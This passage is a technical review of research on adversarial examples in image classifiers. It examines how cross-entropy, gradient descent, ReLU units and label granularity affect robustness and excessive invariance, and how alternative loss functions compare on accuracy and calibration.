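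Nar and colleagues met this second difficulty in their own experiments. When they applied the logistic loss for pairs to networks, it failed to produce a large margin in the input. They replaced it with a squared error that asks the score of every positive example to exceed the score of every negative one by exactly 1:

(score of x − score of y − 1)²

With this loss, the network classified 94.65 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 93.65 per cent for cross-entropy. Under PGD, its accuracy was far higher than the cross-entropy network's and almost the same on training and test images. It was also much higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

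Both attacks were strong standard methods at the time, and Nar and colleagues ran them from a public software library. But they report the accuracies under attack only as curves, and they give neither the number of steps nor the step size, which determine how strong PGD is. They also did not design an attack for the new loss, although many defences that withstood standard attacks have then failed against attacks designed for them.

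The experiment compares pairs instead of single images and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, so it cannot show which change helped. Nar and colleagues suggest that squared error leads gradient descent towards functions that change less steeply. They also concede that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and expect other well-known losses to fail too. Their evidence supports trying other losses on a two-class problem, but it does not show that cross-entropy causes adversarial examples in general.

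### Robust networks that training does not find

If two classes contain nearly identical inputs, no accurate classifier can be robust near them. Testing whether training causes non-robustness therefore requires data for which a robust network is known to exist. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies such data in two-layer ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

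The following example works for any even number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, there are 10,000 training inputs, and input j has the value 100 in position j and zero elsewhere. The first 5,000 inputs are positive and the rest are negative. Two networks each have one hidden unit per training input. Both add the outputs of the units for positive inputs and subtract the outputs of the units for negative inputs.

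- In the robust network, unit j outputs max(0, 0.02xⱼ − 1), so it stays silent until entry j exceeds 50.
- In the fragile network, unit j outputs max(0, 0.01xⱼ), so it responds to any positive value.

Both networks give every training input a score of exactly 1 in favour of its class. An attacker must change an input by a Euclidean distance of at least 50 to flip the robust network's decision. An attacker can flip the fragile network's decision by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 entries that belong to the other class. This lowers the score by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 2, from 1 to −1, but changes the input by a distance of only 2.8.

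Gradient descent on cross-entropy favours short parameter vectors, and the fragile network has a shorter one because its weights are smaller and it has no offsets. The robust network needs an offset of −1 in every unit to block the attack, and these offsets lengthen its parameter vector. For a linear classifier without an offset, short weights are equivalent to a large robustness margin, but in this network the two conflict.

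Vardi and colleagues prove that if the training inputs are few enough and nearly perpendicular to each other, every network that training can converge to is fragile. With m training inputs in d dimensions, a change of length proportional to √(d/m) flips the decision on every training input, although some network withstands changes of length proportional to √d. The same change, added or subtracted depending on the class, works for all the inputs and for every such fragile network, regardless of how many units it has. This matches the early finding that the same altered images can fool separately trained networks.

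For inputs in random directions, the theorem covers only about √d/log d examples, which is a severe limit. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, however, the attack also worked with as many as d^1.5 examples. It flipped the predictions for all the examples close to the smallest score margin, which made up at least 92 per cent of the data. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training, and assigned the labels at random.

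### Clusters and averaged features

A theorem about training inputs does not cover new inputs. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider data in k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The training set can be large, but it must include examples from every cluster.

An example with 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, half of them positive, shows where the weakness comes from. Each centre has a length of 100, and any two centres are 141 apart, so a classifier could have a robustness margin of about 70. A simple linear rule adds up how far the input extends along the positive centres and subtracts how far it extends along the negative ones. This rule classifies every centre correctly, but an attacker can move an input by 1 unit along each of the 100 directions, each time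 towards the wrong class. Together, these shifts cancel the input's extent of 100 along its own centre, although they change the input by a total length of only 10.

Frei and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks, once trained to a low enough loss, approach solutions with the same weakness, even though such networks are nonlinear and could in principle respond to one cluster at a time. These solutions classify new examples correctly with high probability, but a change of length proportional to √(d/k) flips most of those decisions, and adding units does not help. If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate and withstands changes proportional to √d, so the training data contain enough information for a robust decision, but gradient descent on cross-entropy does not use it.

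These proofs describe where training ends up if it continues forever. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse a finite number of gradient descent steps from small random weights. They prove that every hidden unit comes to point towards the average of one class's cluster centres. They train only the hidden layer, and their proof requires on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions for k clusters, or about ten billion for ten clusters. They regard these conditions as convenient for the proof, not as the weakest possible.

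Their second theorem helps identify the cause of this vulnerability. They keep the clusters, the cross-entropy loss and gradient descent, but label each training example with its cluster instead of its class. The network now has k outputs, one per cluster, and predicts whichever of the two original classes has the higher total probability across its clusters. After training, each unit points towards a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands input changes of size proportional to √d, which is the best possible order.

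When a network is trained on class labels, separating the clusters within a class doesn't improve its decisions, and training averages those clusters. If the labels identify the clusters instead, separating them lowers the loss. The same loss can therefore lead to a fragile or a robust network, depending on how detailed the labels are.

More detailed labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that also reaches a loss close to zero on the cluster labels, but its units mix a single centre with the average of its class. A change proportional to √(d/k) is enough to flip its prediction. Gradient descent avoids this network, so its implicit bias favours robustness here.

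To test the idea on photographs, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one 18-layer network on the two group labels and another on the original ten, and compared both on the two-group task. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on ten labels was more accurate than the other as the allowed change grew. They found the same when they trained networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits. In both cases the extra labels took effort to collect, and real classes rarely come with a complete list of their subtypes.

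### The same loss with a different unit

The fragile solutions also depend on the ReLU unit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep nearly the same clusters and the same losses but change what each unit computes. For an input x and a unit with weights w, the output is

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is one half, reduces the output to a quarter of the ReLU output. A unit that points towards the average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, which reduces its output to a fiftieth.

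Such units also suppress the attack that combines many small changes. In the example with 100 clusters, suppose all lengths are divided by 100, so that each centre has length 1, and the attacker moves the input by 0.01 along every centre. In a network of ordinary units that average the centres of each class, the score falls from 1 to 0. In a network with one unit per centre and p = 3, the unit for the correct cluster still outputs 0.99³, or about 0.97, while the 50 units of the other class output 0.01³ each, or 0.00005 in total.

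Min and Vidal prove that the second network withstands almost any change shorter than 0.71, while the averaging network fails at about 0.10. These proofs concern networks that they constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient descent reaches the second network from small starting weights when p is 3 or slightly more, and supported this with an analysis of early training and simulations on ten clusters. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that training with infinitely small steps finds robust solutions on clustered data.

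Min and Vidal trained networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using cross-entropy and ordinary starting weights. Networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the improvement must have a different cause from the one the theory describes. Min and Vidal suggest that networks with larger p keep more distinct patterns within each class.

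The fragility in these results comes from the combination of cross-entropy, gradient descent, ReLU units and coarse labels, so it is hard to attribute it to the loss alone. The proofs do use the loss's exponential decline at large margins to determine where training ends, but they do not compare cross-entropy with other losses. Finer labels and a different unit are enough to produce robust networks on the same kind of data without changing the loss.

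### A good margin reached slowly

In some networks the limit of training is robust, and the remaining question is how long training takes to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse what may be the smallest such case. It has one negative example at −1, one positive example at 1, and a network with two ReLU units:

score = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at zero, where the robustness margin is 1. They use the exponential loss in place of cross-entropy. Once both examples are on the correct side, each unit eventually responds to only one of them, and the boundary lies at

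x\* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

Every further step raises w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, lowers w₂ and raises b₂. The two units end up moving at the same rate, so the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values. The denominator grows only as log t, where t is the number of steps, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the scores increase. The gap between the actual and the best margin therefore shrinks as 1/log t for almost all starting values. Soudry and colleagues found the same rate for the direction of linear rules, but in a nonlinear network the boundary could in principle have moved faster than the weights grow.

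With the usual starting values, both offsets are zero and the boundary starts in the correct place. Training then pushes it away, because one unit starts with a larger weight than the other, and brings it back very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator settles at 1 or more. The denominator must then reach at least 100 for the boundary to come within 0.01 of the centre, which takes at least 10^40 steps.

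The remaining gap is small, though. After a million steps of size 0.05, the denominator in such a run is about 12, so the boundary is roughly 0.08 from the centre and the robustness margin is 0.92. An 8 per cent reduction in the margin would not explain why invisible changes fool image classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that the same slow process probably occurs inside larger networks, but they prove it only for this network.

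The delay occurs because the slope of the loss approaches zero while the step size stays fixed. For linear models, other researchers have shown that increasing the step size as the training loss falls closes the gap at the rate 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether such methods keep the same implicit bias in networks, where too large a step can also leave a ReLU unit permanently at zero.

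## Large input changes that the classifier ignores

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same output when the true class changes, which researchers call excessive invariance. For example, someone can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering about 20 pixels, and a classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong.

Classifiers need some invariance. A digit classifier should give the same answer when the digit moves slightly or the pen stroke gets thicker. Invariance is excessive only when the classifier ignores changes that, in human judgement, alter the class.

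### Inputs that share an output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe invariance through three sets of inputs. For a given input x,

- the layer set contains every input that produces the same values as x at a chosen layer;
- the logit set contains every input with the same logits as x;
- the decision set contains every input that the classifier assigns to the same class as x.

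Each set lies inside the next. If two inputs produce the same values at one layer, all later layers compute the same results, so the logits and the decision are also the same. The reverse does not hold. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) give the same decision with different confidence.

Large logit sets are unavoidable. An ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to 1,000 logits. If the classifier were linear, at least 149,528 independent directions of change would leave every logit unchanged. A large logit set is a problem if it contains both a cat photograph and clear pictures of other things.

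For decision sets, that condition is too easy to meet. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that any ordinary digit a classifier misclassifies as an 8 shares a decision with the real 8s. They therefore limit how far the altered input may be from the original, while Jacobsen and colleagues require all the logits to match.

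The same image can show both excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity. Suppose a picture looks like a dog, but the classifier gives it the same logits as a particular cat photograph. The classifier is too invariant because the huge difference between the picture and the cat photograph has no effect on its output. It is also too sensitive because the picture differs only slightly from a dog photograph that it classifies correctly, and that tiny change flips its decision.

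### Swapping the variables that the classifier ignores

Ordinary networks discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to find out what they ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues built the fully invertible RevNet, a network in which every step has an exact inverse, so running it backwards recovers the input. It outputs as many numbers as it receives. One output per class serves as a logit, and the rest, called nuisance variables, don't affect the decision.

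This invertible network misclassified 29.5 per cent of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4 per cent for an 18-layer ResNet, 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 24.7 per cent for a 50-layer ResNet. Its accuracy is therefore comparable to that of the two weaker standard networks.

To see what the logits leave out, Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. If the nuisance variables held only details such as position and lighting, the new image would show the first image's object in the second image's style. On both ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the new image looked like the second image, although the network gave every class exactly the same probability as for the first. The evidence consists of sample pictures, some with coloured artefacts, and does not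 include human ratings.

They also attacked an ordinary 152-layer ResNet, which has no inverse. They adjusted an image over 3,000 gradient steps until its logits nearly matched those of a different image, and again the picture could show something unrelated to its logits. This is weaker evidence of a separate failure, because the earlier results on small changes already imply that slightly altering an input can greatly change an ordinary network's outputs. The ResNet result may be the same sensitivity, described by comparing the adjusted image with the other image instead of with the original.

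An artificial task with a known rule avoids this ambiguity. The inputs lie on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the class depends only on the distance from the centre. An invertible network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing the nuisance variables, without changing the network's decision. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables alone, was also perfectly accurate and did not fail in this way, so the nuisance variables contained the information that the logits lacked.

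A hand-made rule shows how a classifier can have perfect accuracy and still ignore large input changes. The rule computes a point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and classifies the point as inner if that distance is below 5.5. It misclassifies a random point on the outer sphere only if the ignored coordinate exceeds 8.35 in absolute value, which happens less than once in 10²⁶ points. But if an attacker takes any point on the inner sphere and raises the ignored coordinate to about 10, the point moves to the outer sphere and the rule still classifies it as inner.

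Tests with small perturbations can miss this problem. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied a similar rule that classified points on two concentric spheres but ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates. Only attacks from the outer sphere could change the decision without changing the true class, and only attacks from the inner sphere could change the true class without changing the decision.

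*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise such images. For more than a dozen image networks, they constructed images whose values at a chosen layer matched a photograph's. People could still recognise some images matched at early layers, but images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people's guesses among 16 classes were close to random. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matched to several networks at once can become recognisable, which suggests that much of this invariance is specific to each network.

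### Why cross-entropy leaves information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues use mutual information to argue that excessive invariance comes from the training objective. The mutual information I(y; v) is the amount by which knowing v reduces the entropy of the label y. The logits' mutual information with the label is at least the label's entropy minus the expected cross-entropy, so lowering cross-entropy raises this lower bound. For ten equally common digits, the label's entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats, so the logits of a classifier with an expected loss of 0.02 nats carry at least 2.28 nats of information about the label.

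Write s for the logits and n for the nuisance variables. An invertible network loses nothing, so together they carry all the information that the input x has about the label. One can divide the total in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s) = I(y; n) + I(y; s | n)

The bar means "given". Once I(y; s) is close to the total, I(y; n | s) is close to zero, so the nuisance variables add almost nothing to what the logits already give. But I(y; n) can still be large, because the nuisance variables may repeat the same information. This happened on MNIST, where a classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone had a test error of 0.34 per cent, slightly lower than the 0.39 per cent of the logits.

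As with redundant shortcuts, cross-entropy therefore does not train the network to use every clue to the class. Any other loss computed only from the logits, on the same training distribution, also leaves the nuisance variables unconstrained.

### Independence cross-entropy

The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, penalises label information in the nuisance variables. It adds a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from n. If p is the probability that the main classifier gives to the correct class and q the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it, the loss on an example is

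−log p + log q

The nuisance classifier trains to raise the second term, while the network trains to lower the whole sum. With ten equally common classes, the network has succeeded when the nuisance classifier can do no better than q = 0.1. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a term that encourages the nuisance variables to follow independent normal distributions. The method requires an invertible network because an ordinary one could defeat the nuisance classifier by discarding the class information. An invertible network has to keep that information somewhere, and the logits are the only place outside the nuisance variables.

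Their theorem concerns a shift from the training distribution to an adversarial one. It supposes that training has succeeded completely, so that I(y; n) = 0 on the training distribution, and makes two assumptions about the shift:

- the nuisance variables do not become more informative about the label;
- knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative, so I(y; s | n) ≤ I(y; s) after the shift.

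By the first assumption in the proof, I(y; n) is still zero after the shift, so the label information in the shifted input equals I(y; s | n). By the second assumption, this is at most I(y; s). The logits cannot contain more label information than the input, so they contain exactly as much as the shifted input does.

The proof does not support the theorem's stronger statement that the logits carry as much information as the training inputs did. If an attacker replaced every image with a blank one, both assumptions would hold, but the logits would carry no information. The stronger statement also requires that the shift preserve the total information in the input.

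Logits can contain full information about the label and still lead to wrong decisions. Suppose that after a shift, the wrong one of two classes always has the higher logit. Reversing the classifier's answer would always give the correct label, but the classifier's error rate is 100 per cent.

An attacker who may submit any input can also violate both assumptions. Training can remove label information only from nuisance values that occur in the training data, so the attacker can break the first assumption by running the network backwards on other values and looking for those that change what people see. The attacker can break the second by choosing inputs whose true class depends on whether one bit in the logits differs from one bit in the nuisance variables. Neither bit alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it, so I(y; s) is zero and I(y; s | n) is 0.69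 nats. The assumptions suit a milder change, in which a shortcut disappears or becomes random and everything else stays the same.

### How well the remedy worked

Independence cross-entropy did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST, where its test error was 0.38 per cent, against 0.39 per cent for cross-entropy. Jacobsen and colleagues also kept the logits fixed and gradually replaced the nuisance variables with those of another digit. With independence cross-entropy, this changed the digit's style but not its class. With ordinary cross-entropy, it could turn almost any digit into any other.

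A classifier trained on the nuisance variables now misclassified 27.7 per cent of the test images. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the new loss removed most of the label information. But guessing would misclassify about 90 per cent, and by Fano's inequality, an error rate of 27.7 per cent implies that the nuisance variables still carry at least 1.1 of the 2.3 nats of label information. The theorem assumes they carry none, so its condition was far from met, even if the remaining information was hard to see in the images.

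They then added shortcuts to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single bright pixel at the edge of each training image indicated the class, and the test images lacked the pixel. In another, each class had its own type of background texture in training, and the test images had random textures. All the networks had error rates below 1 per cent in training.

| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures random |
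|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 points, but that figure compares the last row with the first, which differ in both network and loss. With the same network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second, without using any information about the shortcut. But the network still misread a third of the digits when one pixel was removed from the images, although the same kind of network reads ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly.

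### When insensitivity goes too far

Tramèr and colleagues show that one defense against adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. This defense trains the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each training input.

For an image x, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class. If the classifier gives the same answer for all changes up to some ε greater than ε\*, it must be wrong on that altered image. A smaller ε avoids this error but may leave the classifier sensitive to larger changes that do not affect the class. Both problems disappear only if the distance measure places every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

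Ordinary distances do not reliably measure how much a change alters what an image shows. In one ImageNet example, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that treats all changes of this length alike must be either too sensitive to the noise or too insensitive to the change to a pineapple.

To measure the problem, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. For each digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other classes to find a close match, then moved the digit towards that match within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each limit on changes to pixel brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits.

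| Permitted change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| a few pixels, 26 on average, by any amount | program | 55% |
| every pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| every pixel by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| every pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| every pixel by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The paper counts a digit as relabelled if at least 70 per cent of raters agree on a new label. For the first row, however, it reports 55 relabelled digits, 34 that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 relabelled digits at the 70 per cent threshold for the first row and 14 for the second. The higher figures of 55 and 21 probably include digits whose new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70 per cent agreement.

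The networks most resistant to small changes often kept a digit's original label after its class had changed. When the class was changed by altering each pixel by up to 0.3, an undefended ResNet agreed with people on 33 per cent of the digits, and a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. When the class was changed by altering a few pixels, the undefended network agreed with people on 80 per cent, and five robust networks agreed on between 27 and 58 per cent.

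These comparisons depend on the undefended network. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54 per cent of the digits with a few changed pixels, a lower share than two of the robust networks managed, and on none of the digits with changes of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by training networks of the same design to resist changes of different sizes. Agreement with people fell as the permitted change grew. Even a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

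The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for 87 per cent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Of the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network gave 96 per cent their original label, but its answers matched the human labels for only 63 per cent. For the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched the human labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same under changes that can alter the correct answer.

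A network can be this insensitive and still score well on ordinary test data by relying on shortcuts that are hard to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues give an artificial example. The first entry of the input is ½ or −½, and its sign defines the class. The second is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in about 95 per cent of the training data. An attacker who can change each entry by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first entry but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second entry is therefore about 95 per cent accurate under every permitted attack, although it ignores the feature that defines the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar shortcut for the digit 8.

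Randomly shifting and rotating the training images reduced the excessive invariance by making such shortcuts less useful. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. On photographs, networks usually train against much smaller changes, so the harm may be slight. But when *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) moved photographs step by step towards unrelated ones, in directions perpendicular to the gradient, networks trained for robustness stayed confident far beyond the distance they had trained for. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) similarly found images that changed a robust network's response comparatively little, even though they were further from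 a reference image than ImageNet photographs typically are from each other.

Robust training has the opposite effect on some other measures. Feather and colleagues found that it did more than any other method to make images matched at deep layers recognisable, although it did not make them fully recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar finding, that in robust networks it is hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same logits. A robust network's logits can therefore differ between two images that it puts in the same class.

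### How much of image space a class covers

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. They collected up to a million such images and estimated the number of dimensions in which they vary.

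Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions (the principal axes of the data), it equals

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A second measure compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. When there are many dimensions, it gives only a lower bound on their number.

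| Images | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, photographs | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | about 3,060 | about 10 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 250 | about 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet, standard network | over 130,000 | about 20 | 150,528 |

The ImageNet figure uses a probability threshold of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour measure gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard network and about 20 for photographs. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had classes that were lower-dimensional and further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a standard network's classes fill so much of image space that every image lies close to every class, and that robustness requires reducing their dimension.

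The method of collecting the images explains much of the contrast. Random noise already varies equally in all directions. For N images of pure noise with D numbers each, the participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). With a million images, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values for the standard networks. If a tiny change makes the network confident, the collected images are still mostly the original noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave more of a pattern. The link between robustness and dimension may therefore partly reflect how much the noise had to change.

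In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images with a predicted probability above 0.9 has full dimension for every network, robust or not. The probability changes continuously with the input, so it stays above 0.9 after any small enough change to one of these images. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because people still recognise a cat after slight changes to every pixel. The figure of about 20 is the dimension of the photographs in a data set, not of everything that people would call a cat.

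Salvatore and colleagues support the causal link between dimension and fragility with a simplified model, in which each class is an ellipsoid, and with correlations across existing networks. None of those networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. The collected images are more direct evidence of excessive invariance. Images from standard networks look like noise to people, but the networks classify them as a cat or a truck with at least 90 per cent confidence. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

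## Other loss functions on the same training data

Finer labels and different units made some networks more robust, but they require new data or a new design. A developer can instead keep the existing data and design and replace only the loss. Most proposed replacements depend mainly on p, the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class, so comparing them at a few values of p shows how they differ.

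### Six losses on one example

For a classifier with softmax, the formulas are:

- cross-entropy: −log p
- square loss, also known as the Brier score: the sum over all classes of (pₖ − yₖ)², which is 2(1 − p)² with two classes
- label smoothing: cross-entropy against a softened label, for instance −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p) with two classes
- focal loss: −(1 − p)^γ log p
- mean absolute error: 1 − p
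- generalised cross-entropy: (1 − p^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals mean absolute error at q = 1

The table gives the values of these losses for two classes, with γ = 2 and q = 0.7. The last column is the size of each loss's slope with respect to the score margin, which measures how strongly gradient descent pushes that margin up.

| Loss | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.01 |
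|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.693 | 4.605 | 0.99 |
| Square loss | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 1.960 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing | 0.470 | 0.693 | 4.146 | 0.89 |
| Focal loss | 0.000001 | 0.173 | 4.513 | 1.06 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.549 | 1.372 | 0.04 |

An easy example has p near 1. At p = 0.99, cross-entropy still pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.01, while focal loss reduces the push to 0.000003. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at p = 0.9, so at p = 0.99 it pushes the margin down.

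If a model assigns probability p = 0.01 to an example's label, the example is either hard or mislabelled. Cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss produce a large gradient in both cases, which helps the model learn hard examples but also makes it memorise wrong labels. Mean absolute error produces a gradient about a hundredth the size of cross-entropy's, so the model learns little from either kind of example. Any loss based only on p has this trade-off, because hard and mislabelled examples can have the same p.

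Developers can also apply the square loss to the raw scores, with a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This penalises scores that overshoot their targets, much as margin-control losses do. The gradient on a mislabelled example does not shrink when the model strongly favours a class other than the label.

### Accuracy with the square loss

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks, each a combination of a network and a dataset. They averaged five runs per task and kept the published settings, which other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. They changed only the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, the scale of the square loss.

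The square loss was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks. Among the 22 language and speech tasks, it was more accurate on 15, tied on four and less accurate on three. It was at least as accurate on only three of the six image tasks, although Hui and Belkin consider just one of the image differences significant, cross-entropy's higher accuracy with the EfficientNet network on ImageNet.

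Most of the differences were small. Of the nine wins in language, six were by 0.4 percentage points or less. The other three were all on MRPC, which has only 3,700 training examples, and the largest gain there was from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent. In speech recognition, the square loss lowered one network's word error rate on the Librispeech recordings from 10.6 to 9.8 per cent, but raised a Transformer's from 9.2 to 9.4 per cent. Part of the first network's gain came from longer training, since its error rate was 10.3 per cent when it trained for the same number of epochs as with cross-entropy.

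These results suggest that classifiers can reach high accuracy without cross-entropy, but they give little reason to expect a large improvement from replacing it. They also cover only accuracy on ordinary test data, not calibration.

### Calibration and small training sets

The ideal minimisers of square loss and cross-entropy give the true probabilities, but those of focal loss and label smoothing do not. If an input belongs to the first of two classes 90 per cent of the time, the ideal minimiser gives that class a probability of 0.69 under focal loss with γ = 2, and 0.82 under the smoothed loss above. Both minimisers still favour the more likely class, but with too little confidence.

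This underconfidence can partly cancel the overconfidence that comes from long training on a fixed set. For the same reason, these losses could make an already underconfident network more underconfident.

In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) compared the older losses on small training sets. They used these losses as baselines for their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour one baseline over another. They trained two kinds of network from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 images from each of three collections, with five runs per setting. Focal loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in only four of the 12 settings, but had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all six settings where they measured it. The square loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in seven of the 12 settings, and its ECE was lower in all six, but by less than one percentage point each time.

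Their own proposal, generative cross-entropy, compares each prediction with the others in the same batch. For example i with label yᵢ, the loss is

−log [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all inputs in the batch, including xᵢ. Suppose a filter gives each of four emails a spam probability of 0.9. The ordinary cross-entropy on a spam email is 0.105. The generative version divides 0.9 by the total of 3.6, which gives a loss of 1.386. If the filter gave all four emails a probability of 0.1, the loss on the spam email would still be 1.386. Raising the probability of a class on every input therefore gains nothing, and the model has to separate the inputs that belong to the class from those that do not.

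The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Minimising it approximately maximises the probability of the input given the class, as a generative classifier does, rather than the probability of the class given the input. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that generative classifiers can approach their best accuracy with fewer examples, although that accuracy may be lower.

The new loss is provably lowest at the true probabilities if no class's probability is a fixed weighted combination of the others'. This condition holds if every class has a probability above one half on at least one input. It fails if every email has a 60 per cent chance of being spam. In that case, all filters that give every email the same probability have the same loss, whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.1.

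The table shows results for a 50-layer ResNet. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset and training images | Accuracy: cross-entropy | Accuracy: focal | Accuracy: generative | ECE: cross-entropy | ECE: focal | ECE: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 84.1% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 7.8% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 72.5% | 74.1% | 76.6% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
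| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5,000 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 23.0% | 18.2% | 13.2% |

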